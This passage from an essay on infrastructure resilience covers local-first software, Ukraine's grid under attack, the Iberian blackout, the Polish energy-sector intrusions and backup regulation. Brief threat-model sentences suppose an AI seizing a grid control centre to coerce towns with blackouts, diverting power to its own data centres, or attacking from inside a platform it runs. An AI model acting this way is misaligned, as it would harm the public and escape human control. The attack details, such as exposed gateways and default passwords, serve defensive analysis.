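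The three software failures disabled systems. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that an attacker could not have used the Falcon bug to run programs on other people's machines or gain higher privileges on them. The outage is therefore not evidence that someone could have captured those machines through the bug. Someone who captured the company's whole update system would have much greater power, but we can learn little from the accident about how hard that would be.

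Accidents can also make a flaw look less dangerous than it is. Microsoft's bug needed three conditions to coincide, which took over three months. An attacker who knew about it could have waited for a day with reduced capacity and then flooded the gateways with traffic. But companies repair the flaws that cause famous outages, so an attacker would have to find new ones.

### Keeping the main copy at home

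Local-first software, which keeps the main copy of the data on the user's own device, is meant to let people keep working when a shared service fails. In a typical online application, by contrast, the server holds the main copy, and a change does not count until it reaches the server. Researchers at Ink & Switch, an independent research lab, proposed the local-first approach in *Local-first software* (Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019).

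Kleppmann and colleagues set out seven ideals:

- The software responds at once, without waiting for a server.
- People can use their work on all their devices.
- The network is optional.
- Several people can work on one document as smoothly as in Google Docs.
- Files stay usable for decades, even if the company that made the software closes.
- Encryption keeps servers from reading the contents.
- Users keep control of their data, so no company can lock them out of it.

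The last ideal addresses incidents like one in October 2017, when an automated system at Google wrongly flagged several users' documents as abusive and locked the users out.

Older methods achieve some of these ideals. Someone who has an email attachment can open it offline years later, but two people who edit it separately must combine their changes by hand. Kleppmann and colleagues consider Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, perhaps the closest thing to true local-first software. Each programmer has a full copy of the project and can work without a connection. However, Git works poorly with most files other than plain text, and when two people change the same lines, someone has to resolve the conflict.

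### How two offline devices reach the same list

Kleppmann and colleagues combined changes automatically using conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which emerged from computer science research in 2011. A CRDT stores lists, text and other data so that any two devices that have received the same changes end up with the same result, even if the changes arrived in a different order. A common method for lists gives each item a permanent identifier and records which item it follows.

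Suppose two members of a waterworks crew share a repair list, one using device A and the other device B. Each entry has an identifier made up of a number and the letter of the device that added it. The number is one higher than the highest that device has assigned or received so far. The list starts with "pump", whose identifier is 1A, and then the network fails.

On device A, one worker adds "valve" (2A) after "pump", then "filter" (3A) after "valve". Device B has seen only 1A, so when the other worker adds "meter" after "pump", it is labeled 2B.

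| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the network fails | pump (1A) | pump (1A) |
| While offline | pump (1A), valve (2A), filter (3A) | pump (1A), meter (2B) |
| After merging | pump (1A), meter (2B), valve (2A), filter (3A) | pump (1A), meter (2B), valve (2A), filter (3A) |

When the devices reconnect, they exchange the new items. "Valve" and "meter" were both added right after "pump", so the devices order them by identifier. The higher number goes first, and if the numbers are equal, the later letter goes first. "Meter" (2B) therefore comes before "valve" (2A). "Filter" follows "valve" because its record refers to 2A. Both devices apply the same rule to the same identifiers, so they reach the same list without contacting a server.

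Higher numbers go first so that a new item appears where the worker inserted it. An item inserted after "pump" tomorrow will have a higher number than any the device has stored, so it will appear directly below "pump". If a change arrives twice, the device recognizes the identifier and ignores the repeat. When someone deletes an item, the device hides it but keeps its identifier, in case another device later sends an item that belongs after it.

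A CRDT cannot resolve every conflict. If one worker schedules the pump repair for Monday while the other schedules it for Tuesday, the software can keep both dates and let the crew choose. Kleppmann and colleagues found that such conflicts were surprisingly rare in their three prototypes, partly because people tend to avoid editing the same thing at once. But the testers were a team of five and about ten outsiders, and the researchers did not evaluate the prototypes formally.

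### What stays central

With local-first software, people can open their files during an outage, keep working and combine their changes later. They can exchange changes on a USB stick. An attacker can no longer obtain or destroy everybody's data by breaking into one central database. The protection is weaker for a single shared document, because a document copied to ten people's devices is only as private as the least secure device. Users also become responsible for their own backups and protection against ransomware, which many may handle worse than a large company would.

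Most products still rely partly on a central service. Without one, if a person shares a document and closes their laptop before a colleague connects, the colleague receives nothing. Kleppmann and colleagues therefore suggest "cloud peers", relay servers that store a copy and pass it on. People can keep working if a relay fails, though they may have to wait for one another's changes.

An encyclopedia article also titled *Local-first software* notes that several products with that label still depend on central servers for sign-in, backup or synchronization. In 2024 Kleppmann said that the seven ideals were better understood as a "gradient" than a checklist. A product low on that gradient might lock users out during an outage because it cannot confirm their passwords, even though the files are on their own disks. App stores are also a central point of control, since their owners can remove an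 app or block its updates.

The 2019 essay suggests that companies building such tools ask whether all their customers' apps would keep working forever if every server shut down. The Ethereum Foundation later adopted a similar test of whether Ethereum would keep working if the foundation itself disappeared.

Even an app that passes this test usually gets its updates from one publisher. Devices check the publisher's digital signature before installing an update, but the signature shows only who approved it. An attacker who took control of the publisher's signing and update systems could send out a version that erases users' files, or copies and then encrypts them. Devices would accept this version as genuine, so the attacker would not have to break into each one.

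Publishers can release updates in stages, and users can wait before installing them, though waiting also delays security fixes. Staged release works best against a program that misbehaves immediately. Microsoft's July update ran worldwide for months before it caused trouble, and an attacker could build in such a delay. A safer approach would be for several independent publishers to make programs that can read the same files, as Ethereum's developers do with its clients, so that no single publisher's update would reach every user.

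Synchronization could also spread a fault. The CrowdStrike file contained data rather than a program, but the software crashed when it read the file. If many apps used the same code to merge documents, a specially made document might crash those apps on every device that received it.

### Tasks that need a single agreed order

A CRDT ensures that devices end up with the same data, but that data may break a rule, such as one against overdrafts. Suppose an account holds $100, and its owner spends $80 from a phone and another $80 from a laptop while both are offline. Each device shows enough money for its payment. When they reconnect, the merge keeps both payments, and both devices calculate a balance of minus $60 because the owner has spent some of the same money twice.

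To prevent this, somebody must put the payments in order and reject the second one before the seller hands over the goods. A bank can do that, but so can a group of independent computers that agree on the order, as Ethereum's do, so the system doesn't need a single owner. Neither can approve a payment from a device that has no connection to it. A bank could instead let each device spend up to $50 offline. The total would then stay within $100, but the owner could not make an $80 purchase from either device until it reconnected. Rules for offline payments have to make a similar tradeoff between convenience and risk.

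The same difficulty arises when two clerks working offline assign the last hospital bed to different patients, or when two operators send opposite commands to a valve. Keeping both commands would not help, because the valve can carry out only one. Revoking access is also hard. A manager can remove a former employee from a shared document, but the employee's device may not receive the update for days, and nobody can force the device to delete its copy.

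Local-first software is better suited to work in which everyone's additions should be kept, such as notes, drawings, maintenance records and contact lists. A waterworks could use it for the instructions for running the pumps by hand, which staff need most when the network is down.

### Performance and adoption

In 2019 the prototypes' main technical weakness was the edit history they had to keep. The software stored every edit, down to single characters, because a collaborator might reconnect after six months away with changes to an old version. Memory use and speed quickly became a problem when the team used one prototype for its own planning. Version 3 of Automerge, the lab's software for merging documents, came out in 2025, and its developers reported that it used less than a tenth as much memory as the previous version.

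Direct connections between devices were also unreliable, because many routers block them. In 2019, Kleppmann and colleagues advised companies not to replace a proven commercial product with Automerge yet. Ink & Switch's *Local-first Software* describes the lab's more recent work on Keyhive, which addresses access control without a central server, and on Patchwork, a set of collaborative writing and editing tools.

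Local-first software can become standard in a profession, as Git has among programmers, but programmers are unusually able to manage their own files. Adoption elsewhere is hard to count because companies use the label "local-first" loosely. The November 2026 outage suggests adoption remains low in office work, since many institutions still depended on one company's servers for email, calendars and shared files. Local copies would have let their staff keep editing those files, but the institutions would still have needed another way to send messages to the public, such as the UK Supreme Court's portal.

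## Power grids under attack and the case for distributed energy

Local-first software runs on devices that need charging, and pumps, routers and payment terminals need mains power. Electricity is also the service with the most evidence on how well dispersed infrastructure holds up under deliberate attack. Russia has been bombing Ukraine's power system since 2022, and Ukraine has been replacing part of it with small generators.

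### Balance, cascades and islands

The wires of a power grid store almost no electricity, so generators have to produce what customers use at every moment. Operators monitor this balance through the frequency of the alternating current, which in Europe is 50 cycles per second. When demand exceeds supply, the heavy spinning machines in power stations slow down and the frequency falls. Their momentum gives automatic controls a few seconds to raise output elsewhere. If that fails, relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the power on for the rest.

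Voltage must also stay within limits, and unlike frequency, it varies by location. Long lines that carry little power tend to raise it, so operators rely on generators and special equipment to lower it.

Failures cascade because equipment disconnects itself to avoid damage, which can strain the rest of the grid. When an overloaded line switches off, its current moves to other lines and may overload them, much as sand spills over in the model of Brummitt and colleagues. A generator that shuts down because the frequency is too low makes the frequency fall further.

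Part of a grid can keep working when the rest fails by islanding, or running on its own. It needs a switch that disconnects it from the rest of the grid and at least one source that can set the voltage and frequency by itself. Ordinary rooftop solar can't set them because its inverter, the box that turns the panels' direct current into alternating current, follows the grid's voltage and frequency. The inverter shuts off when the grid fails so that it doesn't electrocute repair crews.

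An island also has to balance its own supply and demand. Suppose a town uses 6 megawatts (MW) and has a 4 MW gas engine. If the town can drop 2 MW of demand within seconds, the engine can supply the rest. Otherwise, the engine stalls and everyone loses power.

Restarting from nothing, called a black start, is harder because most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls. A battery, diesel generator or hydroelectric plant has to start first. Operators then energize a short stretch of line and reconnect customers in small blocks, since heaters and refrigerators that have been off for hours all draw power at once. Before the island rejoins the main grid, its frequency and voltage must match the grid's.

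### What Russian strikes destroyed

The International Energy Agency, which has worked closely with Ukraine on its power system, reports in *Ukraine's energy security* that the country had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of dispatchable capacity (plants that operators can turn up on demand) before 2022. Occupation and damage removed 19 GW in the first year of the war, and by the end of spring 2024 only 12 GW remained.

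In March 2022 Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, a single site whose six reactors had a capacity of about 6 GW, or roughly a sixth of Ukraine's total. Most later losses came from missiles and drones. According to Green Deal Ukraina, a research project on the country's energy policy, Russia mainly attacked high-voltage substations in the first winter. It then turned to thermal and hydroelectric power stations, which take longer to repair, and in 2025 to gas production.

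The IEA's *Energy System Resilience* reports 4,500 attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure in 2025, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. Households went without power for 1,951 hours that year, or 22 percent of the time. Large plants remained vulnerable after they were rebuilt. The Trypilska power station was destroyed in spring 2024, and Ukraine had only recently rebuilt it when 19 drones severely damaged it in September 2025.

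The next winter was worse. In mid-January 2026, parts of the country, including Kyiv, had no power for 17 hours a day or more.

| Ukraine's electricity | GW |
|---|---|
| Dispatchable capacity before 2022 | about 38 |
| Dispatchable capacity, end of spring 2024 | 12 |
| Demand, mid-January 2026 | 18 |
| Available capacity, mid-January 2026 | about 11 |
| Small gas-fired generation, early February 2026 | 1.4 |
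| Small gas-fired generation, later in 2026 | 1.8 |

### What small generators kept running

Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) reported the February figure in the table. Companies and public bodies had connected 1.1 GW of these gas engines and turbines to the grid and kept 0.3 GW for their own use. Private investors had built nearly 60 percent of the total. Delo.ua's *Потужність розподіленої газової генерації в Україні перевищила 1,8 ГВт* gives the later total as 1.806 GW. The ministry also counts small renewable plants and batteries as distributed generation. Household solar systems of 5 to 30 kilowatts are the most common kind, according to its *Ukraine’s Energy Sector in 2025* (2026).

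The small plants survived far better than the large ones. According to the IEA, attacks had damaged or destroyed more than half of the centralized generating capacity but only 7 percent of the distributed capacity. Small plants are harder to find, particularly those built too recently to appear on the Soviet-era maps that Russia inherited. They are also faster to repair, since a crew can replace a broken solar panel or battery module without shutting down the others.

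Russia chose its targets, so that comparison is not a controlled test. A missile did more harm when aimed at a 300 MW station than at a 2 MW engine, and some small plants probably survived because bigger targets were still available. As cheap drones multiply, small plants become more worthwhile to attack, and by October 2025 Russia had begun to strike smaller heat and power plants near the front. An AI that could find targets automatically and build drones in large numbers might reduce small plants' advantage further.

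The benefits of distributed energy were clearest for particular services. Kharkiv, close to the front line, kept its heating on in the winter of 2025–26 with heat pumps, mobile boilers and cogeneration units, which produce heat and electricity together. Kyiv was less prepared, and more than 5,500 apartment buildings there had no heat in January. In the Vinnytsia region, the local utility and the owner of a small hydroelectric business set up five microgrids, small networks that can disconnect from the main grid and run on their own. They can supply neighboring settlements during a complete blackout. A children's hospital in the same region used solar power to keep treating patients.

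*Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) concludes that Ukraine avoided a collapse of the whole system despite the heavy attacks. Small generators helped, along with repair crews, air defense and imports, but nobody has measured how much the generators contributed.

### What small generators could not replace

The small gas plants' 1.4 GW equaled a fifth of the 7 GW shortfall in January. If the 11 GW of available capacity included the units connected to the grid, the shortfall without them would have been about 8 GW. That is a worthwhile difference, but Ukraine still depended on a few very large sites. In late 2025, three nuclear plants supplied 7.7 GW, over four times the capacity of all the small gas plants operating a year later. For the winter of 2026–27, the government planned to restore 6.2 GW of the 9 GW it had lost, according to Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити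 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*.

Batteries helped with short gaps in supply. In September 2025 Ukraine's largest private energy company, DTEK, opened six battery sites that together can supply 200 MW for two hours. The IEA says this is enough for 600,000 homes, which is about a third of a kilowatt each. That could run lights, a refrigerator and a router, but not electric heating.

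Many of the small plants also depend on the same fuel. An attack in October 2025 shut down almost 60 percent of Ukraine's gas production, and the country had to import more. Stored gas gives operators some time, but hundreds of separately owned gas engines can all stop if the pipelines run empty. Buldyrev and colleagues modeled this kind of dependence between networks.

Late in 2026, critics said that the program had fallen well short. *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* (Бондаренко, 2026) summarizes a Foreign Policy article in which Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, former head of the national grid company Ukrenergo, calls distributed generation a de facto failure. He still favors the idea and objects to spending on endless repairs to 10 or 15 aging stations instead of on a network that would be far harder to find and destroy. The article says that fewer than half of medical facilities have solar panels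 and batteries, and that none could run on its own for even a few hours. This seems to conflict with the IEA's account of the children's hospital. Panels produce little power in November and none at night, so the solar equipment there may work alongside diesel generators or the grid, as the IEA describes at other hospitals.

Construction was also slow. Helme (2026), in *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system*, reported in September that regional resilience plans were 47 percent complete. Kyiv had started up only about 60 MW of a planned 200 MW of cogeneration, according to ZN.ua's *Київ відзвітував про готовність до зими та обстрілів*. Odarchenko writes in *Pen Pushers Help Engineers Keep Ukraine's Lights On* (2026) that protection for the winter depends on whether local authorities can get their plants running in time. Under local control, each town's power supply therefore also depends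 on how well its own administration works.

Ukraine's grid connections to other countries remained essential. By November 27, 2026, the country had stopped exporting electricity and was relying increasingly on imports (Shakhova, 2026, *Ukraine stops electricity exports as Russian attacks strain power grid*). A system that can operate disconnected from the wider grid is safer if it doesn't always have to.

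### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed completely on April 28, 2025, without being attacked. A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. The report attributes the blackout to many interacting factors: grid oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid drops in generator output, and generator disconnections in Spain (ENTSO-E, 2026). ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that this was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

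High voltage can make power stations disconnect one after another. When the voltage rises too far, a station that was helping to hold it down disconnects. The lines that carried its output are then more lightly loaded, which also raises the voltage, and the next generator reaches its limit. Cutting off customers, the usual remedy when the frequency falls, unloads the lines further and raises the voltage again.

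The first generators disconnected at 12:32 p.m., and the cascade took about 90 seconds. Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Engineers restored the grid by starting plants that can start without grid power and by drawing electricity from France and Morocco.

Small generators played some part in the blackout, though the panel could not tell exactly what they did. According to its earlier factual report, from October 2025, small wind and solar plants with a combined output of 208 MW dropped out in the minute before the first large disconnection. Demand on local networks also appeared to rise by about 317 MW. Either people used more power, or rooftop panels switched off and their owners drew from the grid instead. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade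 Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* lists poor visibility of distributed generation among the final report's root causes, along with failures in voltage control and protection settings.

These generators had thousands of owners, and no one controlled them all. But if many inverters use similar settings, they will disconnect from the grid at about the same voltage, even if their owners don't coordinate or know it is happening. Their shared flaw is then the rule for when to disconnect. Regulators can reduce the danger by requiring small generators to stay connected through brief disturbances and to help control the voltage.

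Houses with solar panels also lost power when the grid went down, even in the middle of the day, unless they had a battery or an inverter that could run disconnected from the grid.

### Thirty Polish sites with the same weak door

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers broke into the control equipment of at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes weaknesses the sites shared. Each used the same brand of device as both its firewall and its gateway for remote maintenance. At every site, the gateway was exposed to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login may have given the attackers access to many of them.

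Inside, the attackers found controllers from two manufacturers. This variety gave little protection because installers had left the default passwords on both makes, and the attackers damaged each in a different way. Passwords, an inexpensive precaution, did protect some of the computers that displayed the state of the equipment. The attackers tried to break into those, failed, and left them undamaged.

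The grid companies lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. Even so, losing all 30 sites would not have destabilized the national grid at the time. Dispersal limited the damage here because each site was small and a restricted type of data link made it harder for the attackers to move from a site into the grid company's network.

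The attackers appear to have automated part of the work with a fairly crude program. When the program failed against one device on a section of a site's network, it did not try the next one. A more capable attacker, whether human or AI, would presumably have continued.

The same group attacked a large heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. It had been stealing information there for months, but security software blocked the program meant to destroy the plant's data. Paganini (2026), in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*, reports that CERT Polska linked the attackers to Russia's security service, the FSB. The large plant had software to detect intruders, while the smaller wind and solar substations were typically unstaffed and much less well defended.

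CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed another victim, a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers stopped its steam turbine and its water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, and customers never lost heat. The attackers got in through a private mobile network, which the plant's owner could reasonably have thought was closed to outsiders. A faulty setting let any device on that network communicate with any other. CERT Polska surveyed organizations with similar networks and found that the same setting was common in Poland. It believes the setting is also widespread abroad.

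### Who can switch off a rooftop

The attackers in the Polish case had to enter each site separately, even if the same password let them in. With household solar, attackers might not need to. Most modern inverters connect to a server run by the manufacturer, which lets owners check their output on a phone and lets the company diagnose faults and install updates. The manufacturer can therefore control the panels on a million roofs as a single power station, and whoever controls its server may be able to switch off or reprogram every inverter connected to it. CrowdStrike's customers had a similar dependence on one company in July 2024, when a faulty update crashed millions of their computers.

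Manufacturers can disable solar inverters remotely. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye.

Regulators sometimes require remote control of rooftop solar panels to keep the grid stable. On a mild, sunny day, the panels can produce more electricity than a region uses, and the grid operator must reduce their output or risk a blackout. Since September 2020, South Australia has required new rooftop systems to have an agent who can disconnect them remotely on the operator's instruction, and it first used this power in March 2021. An attacker who gained control of the disconnection system could also use it to shut off the panels.

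After Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's transmission lines in 2017, many households bought solar panels and batteries, and some kept their power when Hurricane Fiona hit in 2022. By 2025, companies called aggregators could draw on more than 81,000 home batteries at once to prevent shortages, according to the IEA. Owners join automatically, but they can opt out or set a reserve that the program leaves untouched. Someone who hijacked the dispatch system could drain that reserve if the setting exists only on the aggregator's server, but not if the battery itself enforces it.

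The IEA also recommends managing dispersed generators through grid platforms that use real-time data and AI. It acknowledges that dispersed systems create thousands of possible entry points for attackers and calls for strict separation between parts of the network. Coordination makes small generators more useful, but a platform that can control all of them is a single point of failure. If an AI runs the platform, that AI could itself be the attacker and would not need to break in.

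### What hijacking many devices could do

Continental Europe's grid keeps enough reserve to survive a sudden loss of 3 GW. If a household solar system produces 5 kW at noon, 600,000 of them produce 3 GW. One faulty or malicious command from a manufacturer with a few million customers could therefore cut more power than the reserve can replace, though only when the sun is strong.

Researchers first studied the same problem with appliances. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who switches on many internet-connected air conditioners and heaters at once. In its model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1 percent rise in demand, equal to about 210,000 air conditioners, started a cascade of failures that cut off 86 percent of the load. The attacker would not need access to a power station or the grid company's computers.

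*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) modeled the grid's automatic protections in more detail and found much less damage. In simulations of a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points, attacks could split the grid or force it to disconnect some customers, but the protections prevented a total blackout in a wide range of cases. This more realistic model suggests that a hijacker would often cause limited outages instead of a national blackout. The Iberian blackout is a reason for some caution, since protections there did not stop a cascade that began with ordinary disturbances.

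In *SUN:DOWN* (2025), the security company Forescout reported 46 new vulnerabilities in solar equipment from three leading manufacturers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some could have let an attacker take over devices through the manufacturers' cloud services. Forescout estimated that an attacker who controlled 4.5 GW, less than 2 percent of Europe's solar capacity, could lower the grid's frequency to 49 cycles per second, at which point operators must start disconnecting customers.

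The manufacturers repaired the flaws that Forescout reported, but they kept central remote control of the equipment. Lithuania went further in 2024 with a law that bars manufacturers from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. The law does not cover household systems of 5 or 10 kilowatts, which are small but numerous enough to matter together. At the larger sites, a trusted domestic company that takes over the remote access could still be hacked.

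### When distributed energy resists both capture and disablement

Small generators are hard to knock out by bombing because there are many of them in many places, but an attacker could still take them over remotely. Guarding against that requires an on-site control that overrides remote commands, and a person who knows how to use it. The smaller Polish heat plant had both. Ukraine's energy companies learned to keep engineers on staff after years in which the industry had outsourced maintenance. A household can't employ an engineer, but its inverter could have a physical switch that cuts the manufacturer's connection and leaves the panels running. Fixed limits inside the device, such as a cap on how quickly any remote command can change its output, would also help.

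Islanding protects against disablement of the wider grid, and it also makes capture less rewarding. An AI that seized a national control center could use the threat of a blackout against towns that had no other supply. It would have less hold over a town that could disconnect and keep its water pumps and clinic running. Nor could it easily collect the town's power for its own data centers. To gather 1 GW at 5 kilowatts per roof, it would need 200,000 roofs, midday sun and a working grid to carry the electricity. (Whether people should cut the power to such data centers themselves is a separate matter.)

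Once cut off from the main grid, a microgrid with four hours of storage, the minimum that the IEA describes in Ukraine, will not last through a long siege. Microgrids are expensive, so it matters that towns can make the stored power last longer by supplying only what they need most. A 4 megawatt-hour battery would last four hours in a town that uses 1 megawatt, but 40 hours if it supplied only a waterworks and clinic that together use 100 kilowatts.

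The condition of varied equipment conflicts most with Ukraine's experience. The IEA found that nonstandard equipment badly delayed repairs there because crews had to find transformers and switches that fitted each site. Lithuania could send Ukraine two large transformers that worked immediately because both countries had inherited the same Soviet voltages. Austria's grid operator has cut its range of transformers to four standard designs. Uniform parts speed up repairs after bombing, but a cyberattack spreads further when the equipment also runs the same software.

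Operators can largely avoid this conflict by standardizing the parts that don't receive commands, such as transformers, cables, voltages and connectors, and varying the parts that do. Neighboring towns could use interchangeable transformers but different controllers, different remote-access companies and, at the very least, different passwords. The attackers who targeted Poland's wind and solar farms needed only the logins, which were uniform even though the controllers varied.

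## Laws that require backups and what they have achieved

The main argument for requiring backups by law is that whoever pays for them gets only part of the benefit. A town that pays an engineer to keep its power plant running by hand bears the whole cost, although everyone on the same grid benefits. Companies face a similar problem when they decide whether to buy backups. Electricity and financial regulators have required backups for long enough that there is a record of the results.

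### Why firms buy too little resilience

Suppose a day-long outage would cost a payment company $2 million in refunds and lost fees, and would cost shops and their customers another $30 million. A backup system for $1 million a year would cut the chance of such an outage from 20 to 5 percent a year. This would reduce the company's own losses by an average of $300,000 a year, which is less than the backup costs, so the company doesn't buy it, even though the combined losses of the company, the shops and their customers would fall by an average of $4.8 million a year.

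The company might decide differently if customers paid extra for reliability, but customers can rarely tell whether a backup works until they need it. An outage does a firm less harm when it also hits competitors, because customers have nowhere better to go. Banks may also have good reasons to choose the same well-run cloud provider, and none has a reason to consider the danger to the country if they all do.

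The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system, has followed this last problem since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few providers could make the system less stable unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024).

Lawmakers can make firms pay for harm after it happens, as Buterin's liability proposal would, or tell them beforehand what to prepare. The table gives four examples of the second approach, though the Swedish one is an agreement led by the central bank, not a statute.

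| Requirement | Who has to meet it | What they have to do | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU grid regulation (N-1) | Operators of high-voltage grids | Keep the grid within safe limits after any one listed failure | 2017 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Manage and test technology risks; suppliers accept direct supervision | January 2025 |
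| UK critical third parties regime | Four cloud providers so far | Test their resilience, assess themselves and report major incidents | July 13, 2026 |
| Swedish offline card agreement | Banks, card networks, payment processors and shops | Strive to keep card payments for essentials working for seven days without a data connection | July 1, 2026 |

### The grid rule and its exemptions

A grid with N elements meets the N-1 rule if it can lose any one of them and keep working. Under the EU regulation, each operator lists the failures that could endanger its grid and simulates them to check that the remaining equipment would stay within its voltage and current limits. If the operator could not respond to a failure in time, or the problem could spread to neighboring grids, it must correct the weakness as soon as possible.

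Suppose a city uses 800 megawatts (MW) and receives it over three lines that can carry 400 MW each. If one line fails, the other two can still carry all 800 MW, so the grid passes. If demand grows to 850 MW, the grid no longer passes.

Operators are exempt while they switch equipment or prepare a response to a failure. They are also exempt when the consequences of a failure would stay local, unless the national government decides otherwise. The rule therefore protects the wider grid from cascading failures but doesn't entitle a town to a second line. It also doesn't disperse control, since one control room can operate all three lines.

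The same regulation requires operators to consider the voltages at which older power stations may disconnect. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 nevertheless spread through disconnections at high voltage. Checking single failures one by one prepares operators poorly for a sequence in which each failure makes the next more likely.

### When an attacker chooses two failures

If each of the city's three lines is out of service 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more will be out at once for less than three hours a year on average. A planner concerned with accidents might accept that, but an attacker who can cut two lines can do so on the coldest evening of the year and leave the city with half its power.

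After a first failure, the operator must restore its safety margin as soon as possible and treat the reduced grid as the new starting point. A week between an attacker's strikes gives the operator time to do this, but ten minutes probably doesn't.

Beyond single failures, the regulation requires operators to plan for an "exceptional contingency", in which several elements fail at once from a common cause, if the impact would be high or if weather or operating conditions have made it much more likely. They don't have to list simultaneous failures that have no common cause. A shared software flaw is a common cause, but operators can list only the flaws they know about. They must also keep a security plan covering the major physical and cyber threats that their government specifies. These plans are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well they deal with a coordinated attack.

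### A single point of failure in American substations

The United States has a similar planning rule, and its history shows how slowly regulators can deal with a known single point of failure. When a power line short-circuits, a protection system detects the fault and opens circuit breakers to isolate the line. If that system fails, breakers farther away have to cut off a larger area, which disconnects several lines instead of one.

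In March 2009 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, warned that the failure of a single protection component had caused each of three significant disturbances in five years. Le and Kidney date them to June 2004, August 2007 and February 2008 in *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations*. In each case, the equipment meant to contain a fault had no working backup for one of its parts.

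NERC then collected data on the protection systems at nearly 4,000 connection points in the grid and concluded in 2015 that the risk warranted action. The US regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), ruled on the resulting standard in *Transmission Planning Reliability Standard TPL-001-5* (2020). Power lines normally carry current in three wires. If simulations show that a protection failure combined with a short circuit from one wire to the ground would start a cascade, the planner must draw up a plan to correct the weakness. If the simulated cascade requires all three wires to short-circuit at once, the planner has to study possible remedies but doesn't have to adopt any.

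In 2019 FERC had proposed requiring corrective plans in the three-wire case as well, because it doubted that rarity justified leaving a possible cascade uncorrected. NERC pointed out that of more than 12,000 protection failures reported since 2011, only 28 involved all three wires. A breaker failed to operate in ten of those, and none of the ten led to a disturbance large enough to require a report. According to NRECA, the trade association for electric cooperatives, it and other trade associations also opposed the proposal. FERC accepted that such events were too rare to justify the requirement and dropped it. It also rejected a proposal for a two-year pilot to find out whether the remedies were worth their cost.

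The decision is reasonable for accidents, since only about one protection failure in 1,200 was of the worrying kind. But we can infer little from that frequency about an attacker who has disabled the protection system beforehand, because the combination then no longer happens by chance.

An attacker could wait to strike until a spare line is out of service for maintenance. NERC's revised standard, *TPL-001-5 — Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, helps against this by stopping planners from leaving a known maintenance outage out of their studies just because it is short.

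The standard took effect in July 2023. MRO's *ERO Enterprise Endorses Implementation Guidance for Standard TPL-001-5.1 Trip Circuit Monitoring* explains that it covers parts such as a protection system's only communication link or only power supply. Utilities had until July 2025 to draw up corrective plans for these parts, according to Texas RE (2024), a regional body that enforces the standards. That deadline came 16 years after NERC's warning and was for the plans, not the repairs themselves.

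### Banks and their technology suppliers

DORA covers banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto-asset companies. They must test their continuity plans at least once a year, prepare a way to leave any supplier that supports a critical function, and consider whether they depend too heavily on one company. They also keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how three EU financial regulators used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that each critical supplier then gets a lead overseer from one of the three regulators.

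In November 2025, EU regulators named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical technology providers for the finance industry (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that the regulators considered how hard each supplier would be to replace.

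The UK regime places similar duties on suppliers, which Tech Monitor lists as resilience tests, regular self-assessments and reports of major incidents. The rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no supplier until July 2026, when the Treasury designated the first companies, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, oversight covers only the resilience of the services these companies provide to UK financial firms. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

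Neither regime requires a bank to hire a second cloud provider or limits how many banks one provider may serve. Regulators are supervising the concentration instead of breaking it up. Supervision might attract more customers to the largest providers if it makes them more reliable.

Some in the industry doubt that the supervision will achieve much. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the EU list includes some European subsidiaries of American companies, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A subsidiary in Dublin or Luxembourg may have little control over software that engineers in Seattle write and install.

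### What the reviews and outages show

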